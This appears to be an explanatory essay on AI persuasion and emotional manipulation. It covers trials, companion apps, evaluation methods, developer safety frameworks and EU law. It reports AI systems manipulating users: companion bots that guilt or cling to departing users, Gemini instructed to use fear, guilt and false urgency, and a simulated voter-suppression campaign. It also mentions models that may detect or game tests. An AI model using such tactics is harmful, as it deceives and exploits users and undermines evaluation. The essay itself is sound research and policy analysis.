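
### Facts, feelings and human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models shifted people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did worse than the debaters. If emotional insight were the main source of persuasive power,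 one might expect skilled people to do well against a chatbot.

The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

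People also felt less understood by the limited model, by 6.8 points out of 100, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Long replies can contain more sympathy as well as more facts, so the experiment doesn't completely separate their effects. But the human persuaders' own accounts also suggest that facts matter more. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on information, and these were no more persuasive than the rest.

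Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Facts seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

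That experiment compared eight strategies, one of which was to stir people's emotions about the cause. Giving information about the issue had one of the largest effects on opinions but the smallest on signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and stirring emotions fell between these two. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Participants reported afterwards that the strategies had mostly produced the intended reactions, so the emotional strategy probably did stir people's emotions, but it didn't get unusually many of them to sign.

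The conversations changed behaviour most among people who already supported the cause. Persuading them may depend more on asking at a good moment than on changing their minds, so reading emotions might help. But a model can stir emotions without reading them, and the researchers measured participants' feelings without testing whether the model detected them.

### A chatbot that could read the user's pulse

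A much smaller experiment did give a chatbot information about people's changing states. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model received the readings, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. The participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

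Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them. Those are big differences, but with 24 participants, the true effect on opinions could be anywhere from very small to about one point on a seven-point scale.

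Wei and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately. They removed the instructions along with the readings, so either could have caused the difference. The instructions may have made the chatbot argue more confidently. It asked a question in 68% of its replies when it had the readings, compared with 92% when it didn't.

In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost all the replies written with both the readings and the instructions, but in only 15% of those written with the instructions alone. So the readings changed what the chatbot wrote. But a chatbot would also write differently if it misread the person's emotion, for example by treating a fast pulse as fear when the person is excited.

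Researchers could settle much of this by adding a condition in which the chatbot gets the same instructions but another participant's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, accurately reading their state wouldn't explain the effect. If it did worse, the result would be the first good evidence among these experiments that more accurate reading makes an AI system more persuasive.

Telling people about the sensing didn't clearly protect them. Once told, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the readings gave it an advantage of only 0.33 points. But the researchers found no matching drop in how far opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have affected the ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using her signals but couldn't tell how.

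### Replies to a goodbye

The best-documented emotional tactics in commercial products work with almost no reading of emotions. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a simulated friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer.

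The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative by the researchers' criteria, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions claimed to need the user, and others ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

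Four messages give an AI companion little information about a user's emotional state. The manipulative replies don't require that information, only the user's statement that she is about to leave. The audit also doesn't show why the replies were manipulative. Users create the characters on some of the apps, so a clingy character's replies may come from fiction rather than from a company's attempt to keep its customers.

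To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and the participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
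| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asking whether she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Saying that it exists only for her | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper reports that engagement, measured in messages, rose by up to 14 times, while the time people stayed rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. Curiosity explained the effect of the most successful reply, and some other replies got people to write more by making them angry. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. Of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

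The participants had known their companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same one for a year. A long relationship would also give the companion more information if it tried to work out when the user was lonely. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test either possibility, and they never measured whether a companion had identified a user's emotion. Their experiment shows that a fixed line triggered by a goodbye can keep people talking for another minute or so.

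### Fear and guilt

Google DeepMind's study, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested manipulation on topics with higher stakes. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional food supplements. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

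In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly in their effect on what people believed or did. Results on the other topics were mixed. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about the funds and at reversing their preferences about the supplements.

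People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a model may turn to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone. If appeals to fear or guilt did backfire, one reason could be that the model used them on people who weren't in a receptive mood, and a model that read emotions better might have used them more selectively. The study can't test this, because the researchers recorded which tactics the model used but not what it inferred about the participants' feelings. They also didn't study companionship or romance, where people presumably reveal more of their feelings.

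Emotional language can also impair people's judgement without convincing them much. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models rewrote flawed arguments to make them more emotional. Readers became worse at identifying the type of flaw (their scores fell by about 14.5%) but found the rewritten arguments only slightly more convincing. Readers who saw fear or sadness in an argument tended to find it more convincing, which doesn't fit well with the DeepMind result. The models wrote for readers in general, so again they didn't need to read anyone's feelings.

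### Seeming to understand

A chatbot may also gain influence by making people feel understood, whether or not it understands them. Several studies have found that people rate AI's expressions of empathy above those of other people. In two experiments with 641 and 500 participants, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that people rated relationship advice from language models above advice from humans, both for overall quality and for seeming to understand the problem. In the contest with professional fundraisers, people also rated the AI as the more empathetic partner.

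Yet people tend to choose human empathy over AI empathy. A team led by Joshua Wenger let participants choose whether to receive an empathetic response from a person or from ChatGPT. According to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, participants chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a total of 691 participants in four studies.

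People seem to respond to who they think wrote a message as well as to its words. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes a study of more than 6,000 people in which AI wrote all the responses, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the responses more empathetic and supportive than the other participants did.

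A chatbot that passes for a person could therefore benefit from both the quality of its writing and the value people place on human attention. Labelling it as AI would remove the second benefit but might not make it much less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to reduce their persuasiveness.

None of these ratings show that the AI was right about anyone's feelings. Suppose Amy has just received a rejection letter, and a chatbot tells her that she must be hurt and that part of her probably wonders whether she could have done more. She may feel deeply understood, even though the same message would fit almost anyone in her position. If she is mainly upset about having to tell her parents, the chatbot has missed that.

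Researchers could separate the effect of accuracy from that of a sympathetic style by having people describe a problem and privately record how they feel about it. One group would then get a reply that names the right feeling, another a reply that names a plausible but wrong one, and a third a warm reply that names no feeling. If all three groups felt equally understood and were equally easy to persuade, accuracy would matter less than a sympathetic style. The studies of perceived empathy described here didn't include such a comparison.

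### How an inaccurate system can still manipulate

A system can be bad at working out what people think and still be good at changing their minds. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game about beliefs and preferences, not emotions. The persuader wants another player to choose proposal A from three proposals, A, B and C. The other player initially prefers C because she lacks some of the facts, but she will choose B if she learns them all. The persuader therefore has to reveal only the facts that lead her to A, which requires finding out what she already knows and what she wants.

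In the first experiment, the other player was a program that answered questions truthfully but responded only to relevant facts. When the persuader had to ask for information about the other player's mind, OpenAI's o3 model won 6% of the games and people won 29%. When the researchers gave the persuader that information, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. The model could use the information but was bad at getting it, and tended to share facts before it had asked enough questions.

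Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human players. o3 won 51% of the games even when it had to find out for itself what the players knew and wanted, while human persuaders won 34%. With only about 40 games on each side, that lead could be due to chance, but the model was clearly no longer failing. People may volunteer information that the program didn't, or give in to a confident argument. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions. The result still shows that success at persuading people is poor evidence of understanding them.

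A manipulator who reads emotions poorly can also make up for it by contacting more people. Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are desperate enough to accept a ruinous loan tonight. Its software identifies 60% of the desperate customers and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the lender writes only to the people flagged, it sends 220 messages and reaches 30 of the desperate customers. When messages cost almost nothing, it can write to everyone and reach all 50, which does more harm than using the software to choose whom to contact.

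Inferring who is desperate becomes useful to the lender when messages are expensive, or when customers who aren't desperate complain to a regulator. With targeting, 190 people who don't need the money receive the offer instead of 950, which makes the scheme harder to notice. Better emotion reading might therefore help hide manipulation even where it doesn't make it more effective.

### Using the same skill to help

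An AI system that can recognise a desperate customer could also keep loan offers away from her. Wei and colleagues cite systems that use data from wearable devices to offer support during stress or advice on sleep. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, largely by making people feel heard, so seeming to understand may do some good even if the understanding is shallow. It won't be enough for someone in danger, and De Freitas and colleagues also mention evidence that companion apps often respond badly when users disclose a mental health crisis.

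How accurate a chatbot needs to be depends on how it responds to signs of distress. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are in serious distress, and a chatbot recognises 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 114 people, only 16 of them in serious distress. That is accurate enough for asking whether someone is all right or mentioning a helpline, since a person who is fine can say so, but not nearly enough to justify calling the police. The chatbot also misses four people in distress, so it should make help easy for everyone to find.

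A well-designed chatbot could tell Amy that she sounds upset, ask whether that is right, and say that she doesn't have to decide anything tonight. If it has misread her, she can correct it. The chatbot in the headset experiment had instructions not to mention the signals it was using, so its users had no chance to correct its guesses. The coaching company's chatbot could also ask Amy whether she is upset, but it would have to hide why it was asking.

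## How to test AI for deceptive influence, and what the law assumes

Deceptive influence means changing what people believe or do by creating false beliefs, and a multiple-choice test about feelings gives a model no chance to do that. A score on an emotion benchmark therefore wouldn't help much if a regulator were worried about Amy's coaching chatbot. A chatbot that names the right feeling 85% of the time might use that skill to suggest that she sleep on the decision, while one that scores 60% could still deceive customers by showing them all the same false deadline.

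The score can even mislead a regulator who uses it to measure danger. If the company trained its chatbot to notice distress and respond kindly, the score would probably rise, and the regulator would conclude that the product had become more dangerous. To find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, researchers have to look at what it writes and what people do afterwards.

### Trials with real people

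The most direct method is a randomised trial. In its trials with Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes before and after the conversation, gave them a chance to act on their views, and then explained the experiment's purpose. Because people were randomly assigned to talk to a particular version of the model or only read information cards, large differences between the groups are probably due to the conversations.

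To detect manipulation, a trial also has to check whether people end up believing things that are false, because honest persuasion can change their minds and behaviour too. One chatbot might persuade a smoker to quit by describing the real risks, while another persuades him to buy useless pills by inventing research.

Trials are slow and expensive, and no ethics committee would approve one that tested how many lonely people a chatbot could persuade to take out ruinous loans. Trials therefore tend to use small stakes, short conversations and paid volunteers, so they may miss the harm a companion chatbot could do to a vulnerable person over a year.

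### Counting manipulative tactics

The alternative is to read the transcripts and count false promises, appeals to guilt and similar tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call the use of such tactics process harm, and the resulting changes in belief or behaviour outcome harm. In their policy conversations, the version told to manipulate scored over three times as high as the other version on process harm, but about the same on outcome harm. If a company published only one of these measures, its choice would determine whether the first version looked more harmful than the other.

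Counting attempts at deception lets a company examine thousands of ordinary conversations without experimenting on anyone. It also catches attempts that failed, which matter because lying to a customer is wrong even if the customer doesn't believe the lie.

However, a transcript often doesn't contain the facts needed to judge it. For example, a reader needs to know the real deadline to tell whether "Applications close tonight" is useful or manipulative. Omissions are even harder to judge, because every sentence the coaching chatbot writes could be accurate and polite even if it never mentions that Amy can appeal for free.

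Rare tactics are also easy to overcount. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a rater catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The rater flags 180 manipulative replies and 490 others, so the company reports a rate of 6.7%. If the company then halves the real rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, which makes the improvement look trivial. Researchers who know the rater's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-flag rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

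### Simulated users

An AI model can also play the person at risk. In one study, researchers had GPT-4o play users saying goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times. With a simulated gambling addict, researchers can test a chatbot without anyone losing money, and they can repeat the same conversation after every change to the chatbot.

Some simulations include a whole society. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a test from the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model had to run influence campaigns on an imitation social media platform with moderators and opponents. One scenario was a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. The testers used a version of the model with less harm-avoidance training to measure its ability without safeguards. Such a test can show whether a model is able to plan and sustain a campaign, but not how many real voters would stay at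 home.

Tests on simulated people can also be badly misleading about how real people would respond. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, OpenAI's o3 did far worse with a computer program than with human players. A safety team that tested only against the program would have greatly underestimated o3's ability to persuade people. Using a language model to play the user might lead to an overestimate instead, since many models are trained to be agreeable and could give in sooner than a person would.

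### Can a model mark the conversation?

Reading transcripts takes people a long time, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The best evidence on whether this works concerns empathy, not manipulation. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a larger number of online workers and three models answered 21 questions about how the helpers had behaved. Each question applied to some of the conversations.

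The researchers measured agreement using kappa, with partial credit for near misses. Two experts typically agreed at 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at 0.60. The figure for the online workers was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the workers, but the median of the figures in its table is 0.33.) The comparison slightly favours Gemini because its ratings were checked against the middle rating of three experts, which varies less than one expert's rating.

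The averages hide an important exception:

| What the raters judged | Two experts | Gemini and the experts | Online workers and the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini was good at recognising behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question. It was bad at recognising when a helper had dismissed somebody's feelings, though the experts agreed moderately well about that. Dismissing feelings is the item in the table closest to what a manipulation test would look for. The result comes from only 50 conversations, so the true figure may be quite different, but it is a reason to check a grader on each question separately instead of relying on its average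 score.

Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the same questions where the experts agreed with each other. This suggests first checking whether experts can agree on a question, dropping or rewriting it if they can't, and only then testing whether a model agrees with them. Counting manipulative replies also requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. For one question, the F1 score comparing online workers with an expert ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending on where the researchers divided a seven-point scale into "yes" and "no".

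Even if a grader's ratings match those of experts, they may not reflect how the person receiving the replies felt. In one set of conversations, the people seeking help had also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the online workers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with median agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be because the workers and the people seeking help both gave generous ratings. Still, 0.11 is very low, and a model trained or instructed to imitate experts would presumably also agree poorly with the people seeking help.

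An empathy grader could also give a manipulative chatbot a high score for validating a user's emotions and encouraging them to elaborate. The coaching chatbot does both if it tells Amy that it can hear how frightened she is and asks her to say more, even if it then sells her the discount.

### Three models and no people

The errors get worse when researchers combine these shortcuts. For example, they might have one model play a panicked Amy, a second try to sell her coaching, and a third judge from the conversation whether the second manipulated her.

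The seller, the simulated Amy and the grader have all learned from similar text, in which panicking people give in to deadlines. The seller therefore invents a deadline, the simulated Amy gives in, and the grader records a successful manipulation. Perhaps 60% of simulated applicants buy the coaching, while only 10% of real ones would, because most real applicants close the app when it starts to pressure them. Running the simulation 10,000 times would reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point, but the estimate would still be about 50 points too high.

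The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If real people are vulnerable to a tactic that the models don't recognise, the simulated Amy won't react to it and the grader won't flag it. The seller will then pass the test and use the tactic on customers.

Using models from three companies helps less than it might seem, because the six models in the study by Schlegel and colleagues mostly got the same questions right and wrong. The researchers also set the simulated Amy's emotion in her instructions. A seller that identifies it correctly has recognized how a model acts when told to be panicked, and a panicked person may behave differently.

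Researchers can avoid this circularity by involving people at a few points. They might try eight tactics on both simulated users and a modest number of volunteers. If the same tactics work best on both groups, the simulation is useful for choosing what to test next, even if it misestimates how often each tactic works. Human experts can also check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including some for conversations it judged harmless.

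### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these methods alone shows whether reading emotions makes a model more manipulative. To test this, researchers need to vary only how much the model knows about people's emotions.

Researchers could pay volunteers £20 and tell them they will enter a draw in two weeks, with a 1% chance of losing £10. Everyone receives a sheet stating these odds. Each volunteer then writes a few lines about how they feel and rates their mood before talking to a chatbot, which offers insurance against the loss for £5. The insurance is worth about 10p on average, so few people who understand the odds should want it, although an anxious person might.

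The researchers would assign people at random to four groups. One gets only the sheet and a form for buying the insurance. The other three talk to the same chatbot, which is instructed to sell the insurance and to use any emotional information it receives. In one group it receives no such information, in another it receives the volunteer's own description of her mood, and in the last it receives another person's description of a clearly different mood. The chatbot's instructions have to be identical in all three groups, which they weren't in the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues.

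The test needs a group with no emotional cues because false cues could make the chatbot less persuasive. If the chatbot congratulates a miserable person on her good mood, she may stop listening. True cues would then look effective compared with false ones, even if they were no more effective than no cues. The table shows some possible results, with invented figures for the share of people who buy the insurance.

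| No cues | True cues | False cues | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 20% | Knowing the person's real mood makes the model better at selling |
| 20% | 28% | 28% | Talking about feelings sells insurance, whether or not the model is right about them |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | The cues add nothing to what the model picks up from the conversation, and wrong ones mislead it |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | Emotional cues make no difference |
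| 20% | 12% | 20% | The model eases off when it knows that someone is upset |

If only 5% of the people with the sheet buy insurance, the chatbot is effective in every row, even the one where emotional cues make no difference.

Sales figures don't show how the chatbot influenced buyers, so the researchers would also ask people how likely they are to lose the £10 and what they think the chatbot was trying to do. If the extra buyers think the risk is 20%, or believe the chatbot was a neutral adviser, it has probably deceived them. A week later, before the draw, the researchers would offer everyone a refund. They should do this before revealing the chatbot's instructions, because almost anyone would regret a purchase after seeing them. Buyers who know the odds but ask for their money back may have given in to pressure. If they know the odds and keep the insurance, ordinary persuasion is the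 most likely explanation, though a very good manipulator might also leave buyers satisfied.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28%, the experiment would need about 440 people in each group, or 1,800 in total. To detect a rise from 20% to 23%, it would need almost 12,000 in total. The DeepMind trials were over five times as large as the smaller version, so a large company could easily run that version.

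The experiment would provide little evidence about people in a crisis, whom the researchers would have to exclude, or about an AI companion that someone has trusted for months. The model might also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could behave differently in a real shop, so low sales would be harder to interpret than high ones.

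### What developers do about manipulation

Google DeepMind has the clearest threshold for manipulation among the three leading American developers. It announced the threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm is reasonably likely to result. The company would then have to argue in writing that its safeguards were good enough before releasing the model to the public.

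That definition is about changes in people, so a trial is relevant to it, unlike an emotion score. But it doesn't quantify "substantially", and the company calls the threshold exploratory. The company also recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself.

OpenAI used to include persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework now gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Manipulation fits the last criterion poorly, since it usually takes time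 and people can change their minds back. Some critics objected. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. The framework has tiers describing how dangerous a model's abilities are for every risk except manipulation, which OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess.

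OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts, money and an audience, none of which exist in a laboratory. It makes less sense for a chatbot that privately pressures one user at a time, because each conversation may look normal on its own. Monitoring also finds harm only after it has started.

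OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The reported reasons are that an unreleased model broke into another company's systems and that a second model may have reached the critical level for hacking. Both reasons concern hacking, so the rewrite may not affect persuasion.

OpenAI does test for a related problem, emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for it as part of an effort, with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI reported that the changes led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standard. That figure doesn't show whether users became less dependent.

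Anthropic also splits its coverage of risks between two documents. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not persuasion of the public. In a summary of its commitments updated in July 2026, Anthropic says harmful manipulation comes under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. So both OpenAI and Anthropic list manipulation as a category of severe risk in the document they wrote for regulators but not in their main safety policy, and they might not have listed it at all without the regulators.

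### What the EU asks of developers

Much of that pressure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance (European Commission, *Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. When the code came out, artificialintelligenceact.eu gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

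Every company that signs this chapter of the code must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This risk involves strategically distorting what people believe or do, on a large scale or among important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Companies must follow a structured process to identify such risks (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025) and decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025).

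A company can hardly decide that a risk is acceptable without first deciding how much would be too much, and OpenAI's missing tiers would specify that limit. The best argument for waiting is that nobody has a good test yet, and if a threshold is set too early, companies could get credit for passing a bad one. Providers also have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

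### The ban on reading emotions at work and school

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In the Act's preamble, legislators expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. They listed three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests to facial expressions in their 2019 review.

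The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or pulse, and excludes the words they write. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interpreted it as having the same limit in guidelines from February 2025. Under those guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotion from how someone types, but not from the text alone.

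An employer therefore can't use a camera to find out which of its staff are resentful. This ban doesn't stop it from using a language model to look for resentment in their messages, though data protection law might. The ban covers faces and voices, which are weak evidence of what an individual feels, but not written language, from which models have judged feelings better than strangers have.

The legislators also excluded physical states such as pain and tiredness from the Act's definition of emotion. The claim of superhuman accuracy with the best experimental support, that software can catch students faking pain, is therefore not about an emotion as the Act defines it.

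Under the guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally permits emotion recognition from biometric data, but it classes such systems as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to tell the people exposed to them.

### The ban on manipulation

A separate part of the Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it applies to text as well as to faces. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it.

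If the coaching company sold to European students, its 2 a.m. discount would probably not meet the last condition, because overpaying for a few lessons isn't usually a significant harm. Ordinary consumer law already prohibits false claims that an offer is about to end. A lender that used AI to push ruinous loans on desperate customers would be more likely to violate the Act, which also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation if it distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm.

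Neither rule requires the system to have read anyone's emotions correctly. A prosecutor would have to show how the system affected people's decisions, which is roughly what the insurance experiment measures. A count of tactics could help show that the technique was manipulative, but not that the technique changed anyone's decision.

### Would the emotion ban survive better technology?

The workplace ban has no exception for accurate systems. Using a camera to detect anger in employees would be illegal even if it were right 99% of the time. But the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices, and a company with good evidence could argue that the scientific objection no longer applies.

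Whether that should be enough depends on legislators' other concern in the preamble, that these systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching. Better accuracy doesn't address this concern and may make it worse.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are angry with their manager. A poor system identifies 70% of the angry employees and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so it flags 130 people, 95 of them by mistake. A perfect system flags all 50 angry employees and no one else. This protects 95 people from false suspicion, but none of the angry employees can keep their feelings private, and a vindictive manager could punish all of them.

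The case for the ban is weaker where people would want the system to be right. A student lost in a lesson might be glad if software detected the confusion and offered another explanation. Much of the objection to such software is that it would mistake concentration for confusion. If it stopped making that mistake, legislators might reasonably allow it for students who consent, provided that teachers couldn't use the results for grading or discipline.

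The ban would be easier to defend for hiring, promotion and discipline if its supporters relied less on the argument that the science is bad and more on privacy and employers' power over staff. Those concerns apply equally when an employer infers its staff's feelings from their messages, a practice the current ban doesn't cover.
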